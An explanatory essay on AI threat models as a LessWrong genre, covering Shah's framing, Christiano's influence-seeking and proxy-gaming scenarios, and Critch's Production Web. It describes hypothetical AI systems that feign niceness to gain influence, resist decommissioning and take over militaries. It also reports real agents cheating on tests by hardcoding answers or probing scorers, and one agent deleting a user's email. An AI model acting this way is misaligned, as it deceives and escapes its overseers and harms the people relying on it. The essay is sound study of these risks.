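# AI threat models on LessWrong: how stories of alignment failure became a genre

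## How "threat model" came to mean a story of AI catastrophe

LessWrong is an online forum where people post essays on reasoning, forecasting and artificial intelligence (AI). AI has become its main subject. LessWrong's tag index lists some 20,000 posts under AI, more than three times as many as under Rationality. The Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site for researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its posts also appear on LessWrong. On both sites, a "threat model" is an account of how AI development could lead to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential or control over its future. A threat model told as a sequence of events is a failure story.

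LessWrong users sort posts with tags, and they write and edit a short description of each tag. They also vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma. In an annual review, users write assessments of how well posts from an earlier year have held up.

The posts also share some vocabulary. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means any AI powerful enough to matter for the argument. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. In most threat models, people build AGI that is not intent-aligned.

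### The security sense and the alignment sense

In computer security, a threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's capabilities and goals. Someone defending a web forum might assume that an attacker can add new posts and votes and wants to be able to hide other people's posts. No defense works against every attack, so these assumptions determine which attacks the defender has to worry about.

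People working on AI alignment borrowed the phrase but changed what it referred to, which caused some confusion. In a public question-and-answer thread, the alignment researcher Neel Nanda asked Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, why people had written so little about concrete threat models and which good ones had not been written up. Christiano did not think of threat models as things to write up one by one. To him a threat model was "a model of the space of threats", which everyone can make for themselves. Another participant explained that Nanda meant one part of that space, after someone has divided it up.

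The next comment returned to the example of hacking, where a threat would be a particular team of hackers with a particular motive. A threat model would describe the attackers more loosely. They might know one or two flaws that the software's makers haven't found, they might want to steal information, and they might have a helper inside the organization who lacks administrator rights.

Neither version has a plot, because hackers exist and security people can take them for granted. The dangerous AI in an alignment threat model does not exist yet (or did not when most of these posts appeared), so the author has to explain where it comes from before explaining what it does.

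### Shah's talk of February 2021

Rohin Shah made that requirement explicit. On 14 February 2021 he spoke to an online meetup of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, having recently finished a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and joined DeepMind's safety team. In his abstract, which appears in the announcement *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, he begins with the problem that it is very hard to know which alignment research to do. A threat model, roughly a story of how today's world leads to a catastrophe caused by AI, helps researchers decide because they can ask how much less likely a piece of work makes that story.

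In his slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divided a threat model into a development model of how AGI gets built and a risk model of how that AGI leads to catastrophe. He argued that researchers need a risk model to find solutions and a development model for those solutions to apply to real systems. He also argued that both models should use the same notion of AGI, and that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either.

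Shah begins his contrast with the utility maximizer, the kind of AI discussed in much of the older literature, which picks whichever plan scores highest on a fixed measure of value. Its risk model is clear. Almost any goal is easier to reach with power and resources, and impossible to reach once somebody has switched the agent off, so the agent's plans will tend to include gaining power and resources and avoiding shutdown. Possible remedies include making the agent optimize only mildly, penalizing it for large effects on the world, and having it learn the right goal from human behavior. But Shah had no development model, and he answered the question of how likely AGI is to be this kind of agent with a shrug emoticon.

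Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, has the opposite gap. Researchers were already building such systems, and Shah found it plausible that they would lead to AGI. He thought the same of language models, which learn by predicting missing words. But he had no account of how either would cause a disaster, and so no answer to the question about solutions. An account of how AGI gets built can't simply be joined to a separate account of how it causes a disaster. An argument about utility maximizers, for example, has little bearing on neural networks until somebody shows that the networks become utility maximizers. Shah therefore wanted both accounts to use the same notion of AGI.

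Shah's own attempt to fill both boxes he called "bad generalization". Neural networks train on diverse tasks and develop general skills; that is the development model, and it covers language models and reinforcement learning alike. Then something about the world changes, for example a pandemic begins. The AI uses its general reasoning to adapt. It goes on having a large impact but no longer does what people want. Shah rated the development half "more likely than not", and this time he could list remedies:

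- training on the right objective
- interpretability work, to check that the network has learned the right concepts
- adversarial training, which means searching for cases of bad generalization
- choosing data and architectures that favor the wanted behavior
- noticing unfamiliar situations and falling back on a safe default

The model is close to what researchers now call goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training feedback was correct. They distinguish this from specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Shah's list starts with the objective itself, so his version allows for both.

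It is plausible, but unproven, that Shah introduced the term "threat model" to alignment. A commenter on an overview that Nanda posted in December 2021 wrote that, as far as they knew, Shah had done so. The dates on LessWrong's tag page for such posts, *Threat Models (AI)*, are consistent with this. The page lists four posts older than Shah's talk, none with the phrase in its title. The first listed post with the phrase in its title appeared less than six weeks after the talk. Still, many people on the forum knew the phrase from security, and any of them could have applied it to AI earlier in a comment or a conversation.

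### The posts of 2021

The first of these stories with "threat model" in its title was Steven Byrnes's "My AGI Threat Model", published on 25 March 2021. Byrnes, who studies how AGI might resemble the brain, opened with Shah's call for such stories and kept Shah's two headings. His development model describes an agent with three learned parts: a model of the world, a value function that judges how promising a plan or situation is, and a planner that chooses actions. All three keep learning after deployment. Programmers write a fourth part, which assigns rewards. Byrnes expected far more people to work on the learning than on what to reward.

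The risk model follows from this layout. The reward can differ from what people want, which the field calls an outer alignment failure, and the value function can differ from the reward, which it calls an inner alignment failure. Byrnes imagined an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, converts to panpsychism (the view that mind is everywhere) and stops valuing human lives above those of ants.

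Shah disagreed with some details but liked the post because it supplied both halves. One commenter challenged the development half. After GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, most researchers expected to train a system once on an enormous amount of data, so an agent that must keep learning in use looked implausible. Byrnes stood by the assumption, but the point of disagreement was clear.

Six more posts that now carry the tag appeared within twelve weeks. One was Andrew Critch's set of stories about multipolar failure, or failure in a world with many powerful AI systems or actors, none of them dominant. Critch blamed what he called robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs), which tend to continue no matter which agents carry out their steps. Christiano added a sequel to his *What failure looks like* (2019). That earlier post was the source of two other staples of the genre, the proxy and influence-seeking.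 A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, such as reported crime for actual crime. Influence-seeking is behavior that expands a system's own influence, whatever its final goal.

Mark Xu's "Less Realistic Tales of Doom", from May, consists of nine very short fables, each with a moral. Xu reasoned that a realistic story has to weave together so many political and technical considerations that its author leaves out the less probable paths, so he wrote about those instead. In one fable, a company trains an AI research assistant and finds it more profitable to keep than to sell. By about the fifth generation, AI systems run nearly the whole company, which quietly acquires vast resources and takes over the world. The moral is that a fast takeoff might come from companies with good information security that earn more by using their AI in-house than by selling it.

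In June, the research group AI Impacts made story-writing a group exercise. The announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, invited people to spend two days writing plausible future histories, criticizing the implausible parts of each other's, and revising. One sample criticism was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Daniel Kokotajlo, who organized the workshop with Katja Grace, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for it. He started with 2022, then wrote each later year as a continuation of the ones before. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) gives a purpose beyond practice, which is to check whether abstract views about the future have any plausible concrete version.

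By September there were enough scenarios to compare, and Sammy Martin and Sam Clarke sorted seven of them by speed, by the number of AI systems that take over, and by the kind of misaligned goal those systems have. In a second post, Martin examined what each scenario assumes about society. The fast scenarios assume little beyond a sudden jump in capability, since nobody has time to react. The slow ones assume enough competitive pressure and poor decision-making that many people go on deploying a dangerous technology for years, sometimes through visible accidents. The slow stories therefore don't obviously require fewer assumptions, even if a reader finds them more believable because they look more like ordinary life.

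### The tag

The tag's three-sentence text defines a threat model as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out", gives Shah's combination of development model and risk model as the ideal, and refers readers to a sister tag. The edit credits on an older copy, LessWrong's *Threat Models*, show that a user called Quinn wrote nearly all of the text, contributing 266 characters to Jacob Pfau's 33 and Multicore's 5. Pfau's 33 characters match the length of the line about the sister tag.

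LessWrong shows no creation date for the tag, but the wording of its definition comes from Shah's slides and so cannot be older than February 2021. The tag was still called "Threat Models" in April 2024. The "(AI)" was added later, perhaps in the last recorded edit, which the user Ruby made on 14 December 2024. The renaming did not change the definition.

The oddest entry, a 2023 post about whether a prion disease of deer will spread to humans (170 points), is there because of the tag's old name. It fit a tag called "Threat Models" that mentioned AI only as an example. Other off-topic posts are there because writers mostly tag their own posts, and one thought the tag suited an essay on free software.

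About a hundred posts had the tag in September 2026, in roughly four forms. Some are narratives, such as "Scale Was All We Needed, At First" (299 points) and Christiano's sequel, "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (264). Others are arguments, often in numbered claims. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which also has the highest score under the tag (1,045). Ajeya Cotra's 75-minute post arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI leads to takeover has 388. Others are taxonomies, including "Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty" (165) and Martin and Clarke's comparison (79). Most of the remaining serious entries focus on a single mechanism. For example, Nate Soares's post on the sharp left turn (282) describes a possible rapid gain in AI capabilities after which alignment methods that had worked stop working.

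Taxonomies have the lowest karma of the four kinds of post, though karma depends on how many people will finish reading a post as well as on its merit. People are still writing new posts, but of the eight from 2026, only "Personality Self-Replicators" has high karma, at 173. "The Simplest Case for AI Catastrophe" has 77, and several others have one point.

A related LessWrong tag, *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, is for narratives that make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable". In November 2025 it held 45 posts. "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (432 points) topped the list, followed by Gwern Branwen's "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (410). The distinction between the tags is vague. Critch's post has both, but Branwen's story lacks the older tag even though it presents a very concrete threat model.

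### What readers expect of such a post

Authors usually begin by stating their assumptions. Byrnes said he would assume a slow takeoff because if humanity fails with years to respond, it would also fail with only weeks. Martin and Clarke warned that they might have misread other people's scenarios and asked for corrections.

Disclaimers about detail are nearly as common. Christiano told Nanda that anything concrete "is almost certainly wrong", and that it is demoralizing to publish a story that any reader with the right background can see is wrong. Xu asked readers to treat his stories as fables, and Kokotajlo claimed only that he knew of no other future history that was as detailed as his and clearly more plausible. Others offer variants so that the argument does not depend on one chain of events. For example, the old story of a single AI that becomes superintelligent in a laboratory now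 has an outer-misaligned and an inner-misaligned version.

Other people then explain and review the post. *What failure looks like*, for example, got a distillation of its comment thread in July 2020 and a long clarification by Clarke that September, and two users have since reviewed it. By 2023, writers were labelling their own work as failure stories, with titles like "Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)" and "A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)".

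Shah's two-part definition has influenced practice less than its place on the tag page suggests. The commenter who credited Shah with the term also complained that Nanda's overview, despite its title, dealt almost entirely with risk models rather than threat models. DeepMind's researchers did apply the definition in their 2022 *Threat Model Literature Review*, where they counted "lack of development model" as a weakness of one argument about power-seeking AI.

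### Complaints about the genre

Shah made his remark about the lack of compelling examples before most of these posts appeared. Years later, after seeing many more examples, he told Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* that the arguments justified a lot of work on prevention, but that none had persuaded him to expect catastrophe by default. Developers were still training AI on tasks that ran for a week at most, and he thought such training would more naturally teach a system to seek short-term reward than to develop goals spanning years.

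Another complaint is that the stories are vague where they most need to be exact. *On thinking about AI risks concretely*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a common argument on LessWrong that exactly how a superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't matter, just as we can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win at chess without knowing his moves. The essayist thinks it matters a great deal, because people can only block a path that somebody has described. Four well-known stories each end differently. Humanity dies of bioweapons and drones in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, and in the other three of mirror-life mold and conventional war; of exhausted farmland, water and oxygen; or of nuclear missiles. The charge that LessWrong avoids specific scenarios is hard to reconcile with the many collected under one of its tags. The essayist's criticism of the endings is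 stronger, though the essayist concedes that their authors probably never cared most about that part.

Concrete scenarios can also mislead. The forum post *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* includes a 2002 passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias". People encounter ideas about the future mostly in fiction, so they overrate the scenarios that would be fun to watch. Sudden extinction without warning would make a poor film, but it may be more likely than a war with robots. AI Impacts hoped that a large and varied collection of vignettes would reduce this bias, which is reasonable if the writers have different tastes.

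In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Ihor Kendiukhov argued that the famous stories of AI catastrophe assume far too much human competence. They pit a very intelligent AI against a reasonably capable civilization, because the writers want to convince sceptics. He would rather ask whether a moderately superhuman AI could defeat a civilization that handles new technology badly. He cited real blunders as evidence. At OpenAI, a bug flipped the sign of a reward, and the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could while the team slept. An alignment director at Meta had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. Kendiukhov wanted stories in which a government orders a lab to drop its safety tests, a company skips an alignment technique because it adds 2% to costs, and people openly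 help a misaligned AI because they find it exciting or profitable. He thought Christiano and Critch came closest, though neither made incompetence the subject.

The blunders he lists did limited damage, so they support his view that people are careless better than the step from carelessness to extinction. One commenter questioned that step, arguing that AI research needs chip factories, working software and a usable internet, and that a badly run world might wreck these before it built anything able to kill everyone. The commenter imagined an internet so full of scams and broken code that people go back to paper. Another observed that nearly everyone who takes incompetence seriously wants to pause AI development, which leaves hardly anyone looking for other remedies. A third suspected that optimists and pessimists about alignment disagree largely because they differ on how competent they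 expect organizations to be. Someone also defended *AI 2027*, whose lead author, Kokotajlo, reportedly does not regard the US government in it as competent. The reply was that many scenarios do assume incompetence, "just not enough of it".

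## Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019)

Paul Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019. He thought that if people spread AI through the economy without first solving intent alignment, failure would probably not match what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. If AI improved fast enough, he expected something closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems playing out inside one laboratory.

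The post never uses the phrase "threat model". The post appeared almost two years before Shah's talk and became part of the genre only when LessWrong users tagged it. Under Shah's two-part definition, its development model is just that researchers keep using machine learning, which tries many candidate policies and keeps those that score well. Nearly everything else in the post is the risk model, which has two parts.

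### Part I: you get what you measure

Christiano's first example is persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. The persuader can try many strategies and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search it for whatever sways him. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Trial and error therefore doesn't work, and the helper has to understand why the advice will turn out well. Christiano draws the same contrast between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live good lives, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources.

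Institutions already favor goals they can measure. Machine learning strengthens that preference because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Christiano expects human reasoning about the future to lose influence as reasoning improved by trial and error overtakes it. He expects people to try to direct machine learning systems by giving them proxies for what they care about, and he expects the proxies to work well at first.

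Law enforcement is one example. The public wants to be safe, which is hard to measure, so the police use AI to reduce complaints and increase residents' reported sense of security. Preventing crime achieves both, but so does hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, or coercing and manipulating citizens, and a strong enough optimizer will find those methods too. Human police have already done some of this. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' promotion and pay, and officers began to underreport crime. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%.

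People eventually caught the CompStat problem, and at first they would catch the AI version too. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined a system that lengthens the crime report form so that fewer people fill it in. Officials would soon notice and fix this, and the commenter thought it would take many rounds of fixes before the system found a trick nobody could detect. Christiano accepts that repairs work for a while. But as the systems grow more complex, repairing them becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people use trial and error for that too. The repair process then needs its own measurable target, perhaps the number of abuses that auditors find, and this target also differs from the real goal. Eventually, millions of systems oppose any large reform that would set back their simple goals.

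In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may be no moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Many will sense it, but their campaigns for reform will be poorly aimed. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily, and the systems will be optimizing for the appearance of prosperity, among other things. Informed observers will have honest doubts, because people really will get richer for a while and the loss of control will resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. They can reasonably ask whether the systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

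### Part II: influence-seeking

Some patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies, tend to expand their own influence. Unless something competes with or suppresses them, they come to dominate the systems they are part of. Christiano worries that machine learning will produce such patterns by accident. Training tries huge numbers of policies, and some will eventually understand the world well. A policy that seeks influence and understands its situation will do well in training, because that is how it gets influence.

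One reader found this circular. Christiano replied with the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. Such a policy can reason that scoring well now will get it more paperclips later, so it scores well and training keeps it. Another commenter pointed to a real AI that was supposed to win a boat race but instead drove around collecting power-ups, and asked why it didn't finish the race to fool its makers if seeking influence was such a good strategy. Christiano answered that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking that arises inside a system because training happens to select for it, rather than about systems that calculate that influence would serve the goal they were given.

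Christiano did not claim to know how often influence-seeking would emerge. It scared him that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was reassured that training changes policies gradually, so a system might be roughly doing the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Even then, a more capable system with a slightly wrong idea of its goal could improve its score equally well by understanding the goal better or by seeking a little more influence. He thought it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time, even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

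Suppressing influence-seeking behavior is difficult because developers can select only for what they can see. If they give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. Inspectors therefore have to understand more than the systems they inspect. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the inspectors must also be AI, and the same pressure applies to them.

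At first the influence-seekers make money for their owners, give sensible advice and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated corporation runs off with its money, or the law-enforcement system from Part I seizes resources to stop officials from decommissioning it. If society handles these small failures well, it may never see a medium-sized failure that would provoke a serious response. Meanwhile dependence on automation grows until people could no longer recover if many systems failed together. The systems then have more to gain from controlling what comes after a collapse than from continuing to behave well.

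The collapse probably starts with a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems malfunction, which puts others in situations unlike their training, and those fail too. Frightened people make it worse. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster of this kind, but here they would have to do so among powerful influence-seeking systems that they can't get rid of. The collapse could also happen quietly. Military leaders might find that nothing obeys their orders, including the forces they would send to restore control.

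Christiano warned that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". He was more confident in the general claim that things go badly if training routinely produces influence-seekers and people can't select against them.

### What the first readers disputed

In the most upvoted comment, Wei Dai listed five catastrophes that the post leaves out or obscures. In one, AI-powered propaganda drives everyone effectively insane. In another, groups of humans settle different parts of the universe and build utopias that are in fact terrible. In a third, AI-run companies merge until a single AI controls a whole economy and turns on humanity. Christiano replied that some of these would worsen the failures he described, and that others were separate from intent alignment, the only problem he had meant to cover. Wei Dai thought the line between the two groups was unclear, and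 worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the only thing to fear.

Carl Shulman cited a *Vox* article as evidence that the story was already being misunderstood. The article described Part I as a scenario in which humans become irrelevant but survive, and treated "influence" as skill at persuading people. Shulman objected that Christiano's wording hid the role of robot armies. If AI systems controlled all the effective militaries and were in conflict with humanity, he argued, they would win by force. Christiano conceded that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, and that the last sentence of Part I, about human values surviving as one force among many, was misleading. He said a robot takeover might follow within about a year once events were out of control, and that he had written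 about the earlier period because people could still act then.

Shulman also doubted that the world of Part I could last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align the rest, and people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose everything. He and Christiano started from different expectations. Earlier in the thread, Christiano had written that he expected alignment to go well enough in the median case, so the failures he found most realistic were near misses, in which AI systems avoid killing people or tampering with cameras for a long time. Someone who expects things to go badly will find total failure more realistic.

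Two other commenters asked what AI adds to these problems. Tobias Baumann noted that people and organizations have always pursued easily measured goals and sought influence, and that societies usually keep this within bounds. Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether the post simply described the present. Christiano replied to Baumann that current machine learning consists largely of trying things and doing more of what works, which gives it an advantage at easily measured goals. He agreed that this is not necessarily true of all AI.

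The most damaging criticism of Part II came from Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. Ngo first asked why the most influential systems would want a catastrophe, since they have the most to lose. He argued that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that this is unlikely unless they can coordinate. Wei Dai pointed to China's warlord era, when many commanders seized power without much coordination. Over a year later, Ngo reread the post, hoping to quote its examples of influence-seeking agents, and found them too vague to use. The post does not specify what the failing systems are doing, whether they must control armies or infrastructure, or how well they must cooperate to stop people from disabling them one at a time. Ngo came to think the scenario was less likely. *What failure looks like* does explain why the systems would turn on people at the same time (the shared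 shock), but not how they would keep power afterwards.

Reviewers for LessWrong's annual review were kinder. Shah agreed that the post was light on detail but thought Part II was a good abstract description of the kind of scenario he was trying to prevent. The user niplav found Part I convincing but Part II less so, because it would require systems of very different intelligence to turn on people at about the same time, and any that acted early would serve as a warning.

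### Can Part I be permanent?

Ben Pace condensed the post to half its length and the comments to under a tenth of theirs. He named the two parts "failure by loss of control" and "failure by enemy action", which could suggest that only Part II involves agents. Some readers took Part I to be about narrow tools with no goals of their own. A commenter on Pace's summary corrected this, citing an exchange between Ngo and Christiano. Clarke's later, very short summary begins with "many agentic AI systems". The correction matters because people can switch off tools that merely optimize a bad measure, so Part I needs some reason why people can't switch the systems off.

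Clarke spent about 70 hours looking for such reasons and found five:

- Each company or government gains in the short term from using AI with bad proxies and loses ground if it stops alone.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against regulating them.
- Observers honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because every available statistic is improving.
- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people lose the skills to replace them.
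- The systems themselves resist correction.

Clarke looked for these mechanisms in history, and the closest match was the colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes each gained by trading land for British guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. For a time most Māori were better off, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty they knew would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Shah liked the analogy and thought dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect Part I to become permanent. But the colonists had their own aims and used force to pursue them, so the case supports the fifth mechanism far more than the idea that bad measures alone can trap a society.

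A commenter on Nanda's 2021 overview of alignment made this point by going through the five mechanisms. The commenter argued that competition and honest disagreement need not get worse over centuries. Lobbying by AI companies is a problem of bad people in charge, which intent alignment wouldn't fix. Dependence explains why society would keep AI, but not why it would keep *misaligned* AI. YouTube, for example, depends on its recommendation algorithm but still changed it from maximizing clicks to learning from human feedback. That leaves only resistance by the systems, which means the AI is seeking power.

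Christiano replied and largely agreed. He saw the catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of "misaligned power-seeking", which he considered the main way the problem becomes permanent. Without it, he thought, bad proxies might keep people from using AI to improve things like governance, which would be a missed opportunity but not in itself an existential risk. On this view, Part I explains how people hand over control without noticing, and Part II explains why they can't take it back. Christiano gave much the same picture to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast *AXRP*, in December 2021. He described a world with ten bad employees for every human, some of them running the armies. He thought people would probably not fight back much, and compared them to a rich person who gives instructions and can never find out why nothing happens.

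Otto Barten went further in February 2024 and put the chance that either part leads to an existential catastrophe below 0.1%. Barten assumed that each AI would be far too weak to take over alone and would run perhaps 1% of the world at most, and that the AIs would have conflicting goals and be deployed years apart. Barten argued that scattered failures of that kind would not kill isolated peoples who barely use technology, and that humanity recovered even from the fall of Rome. As a remedy, Barten favored ordinary regulation of how people use AI.

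Critics replied that Barten's assumptions ruled out the danger from the start. One put the chance of extinction in Christiano's scenario at about 90%, noting that humans have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to. Another expected AIs with different goals to cooperate whenever it benefited them, as people do. Barten accepted that Christiano had more powerful systems in mind and became less sure of the 0.1% figure, but still thought extinction unlikely because if an AI chief executive endangered the public, an AI journalist would expose it. This safeguard works only if the proxy the AI journalist optimizes for still tracks the truth, which Part I gives reason to doubt.

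### Researchers' views, 2020 to 2025

In August 2020, a survey that Clarke helped run asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. Seventy-five answered. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, which were a single hostile superintelligence, Part I, Part II, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. It was 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one of them. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey, published in June 2021, defined Part I to exclude cases where Part II also happens. Christiano gave up that version of Part I six months later.

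Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, used to expect AI to go wrong in roughly the way Christiano described, with scheming by AI systems added earlier on. *Catastrophe through Chaos* (January 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He now expected developers to align AI well enough to make it strategically very valuable, but not well enough to make superintelligence safe. Closing that gap would take between six months and three years, with at least three companies in close competition. War, misuse, a power grab by a company or a country, and rogue AI would all become serious dangers at once. Everyone would act understandably under pressure, and one of these dangers would turn into a catastrophe.

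Hobbhahn found this story unsatisfying because it gives researchers no single problem to work on. In Hobbhahn's version, nearly everyone knows that something is wrong but few can do anything about it, whereas in Part I of Christiano's, people can't tell. Hobbhahn and Christiano agree that people will put up with misbehavior from useful systems. Hobbhahn imagined developers admitting that their AI sometimes schemes, but adding that it is "really good at coding".

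### Agents that cheat

Current AI agents misbehave in a way that resembles the first step of Part I. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it reaches a goal through a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. Models have searched online for existing solutions, written the expected answers directly into their programs, and tried to break into the testing system to find out how it scores them. According to CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* (July 2026), nearly every model in the institute's research tried to cheat.

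UK AISI's findings, which come from tests of cyber skills, fit Christiano's claim that systems trained to score well can end up pursuing the score at the expense of the task. They don't test his later claim that people lose the ability to notice, because they count only the cheating that testers caught and would miss a model that had learned to cheat only where testers don't look. The findings also don't show that the models want influence, and the institute does not take cheating to imply an intent to deceive.

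## Critch's "What multipolar failure looks like" (2021)

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argues that such processes could lead to human extinction without any one human or AI being the cause. By the end of 2021, Christiano had traced the permanent loss of control in his 2019 post to AI systems that seek power.

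A group of people walking to a restaurant shows both properties of a RAAP. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and the group will still arrive if people swap places.

Critch noticed that the easiest way to keep one person out of a restaurant may be to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Similarly, he suspected that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all companies face. He did not think of these processes as agents with goals, or think all of them were bad. For example, he supported a proposal to have competing organizations develop ways of regulating AI.

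### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a company's cash flow and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly and settle conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, including some chief executives. Companies that automate less fall behind.

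The most automated companies close deals faster and start trading mainly with each other in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. Together these companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers get generous retirement packages.

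Each company now aims, loosely speaking, to maximize production in its industry, but its true objectives are encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business during the early boom. People have plenty of cheap goods. Because human-run banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, leaving auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts are little help because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are better off.

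Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

Critch then retells the story with some details changed. In the engineering-first version, the original product is a coding assistant that replaces engineers, and software for managers comes later. In another version, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on spending. Some countries loosen their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and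 everyone who depends on them. All three versions end with the same sentence about farmland, water and oxygen.

Critch told variants of the same story to show that the ending does not depend on who automates first, whereas other writers offer variants in case they have some details wrong. He described competitive pressure as a control loop that favors faster production and eliminates slower production, including production by humans. Someone who recognizes this loop can predict that machines will replace people without knowing whether managers or engineers will be replaced first.

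But all three versions assume that the pressure is strong enough, so they aren't evidence that it is. A later reviewer, who makes everyone they mentor study the post, had the reservation that Critch assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, but large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

### The fast stories

Critch also wrote stories that play out quickly. In "Flash War", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In one variant, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officials have public instructions to retaliate if the system reports an attack. Either way, a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Both variants rely on threats of annihilation to deter attacks, and relying less on such threats would reduce the risk, as would better detectors.

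The fast Production Web starts with free software for creating automated organizations that broker deals in a new digital currency. By day 150, these organizations do business with almost every major company. By the end of the first year, they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and nearly everyone is delighted. In the second year, three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, dividing up the planet to avoid fighting over it.

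### Two explanations of the same disaster

Someone looking back on the Production Web could blame the combined behavior of many agents, none of them mainly responsible. Under this agent-focused explanation, the remedy would be to make sure every agent has a strong enough preference against human extinction. The agent-agnostic explanation is that pressure to produce gradually excluded humans from control and then drove them extinct. The remedy would then be to reduce that pressure and find demonstrably more cooperative ways for companies to interact.

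Critch thought both explanations could be true, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. He also thought both remedies were valuable and arguably necessary, but he worried that few of the technical researchers who cared about extinction were working on agent-agnostic processes.

### The dispute with Christiano

In the comments, Christiano objected that the Production Web was a story about ordinary misalignment. He asked why any company would maximize production if its AI were aligned with its shareholders, who want production only for what it gets them. Competition can explain why companies invest so much, but not why the owners never receive the proceeds. Humans also compete, trade and save, yet most of what they make ends up as things people want.

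Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought the systems were simply not aligned with their users. Critch asked for a specific decision in the stories that showed this. Christiano responded by asking what an aligned AI chief executive would decide as its company stopped benefiting humanity. He asked why it wouldn't explain the situation to the board, and why, if food and oxygen were running out, it wouldn't work as hard to secure them as other machines were working to secure electricity.

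Critch answered with a more detailed account of the boardroom. At first, the directors correct an automated chief executive at regular "alignment check-ins". These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal. Critch therefore saw the problem as a bargaining failure between boards whose AI systems were following instructions.

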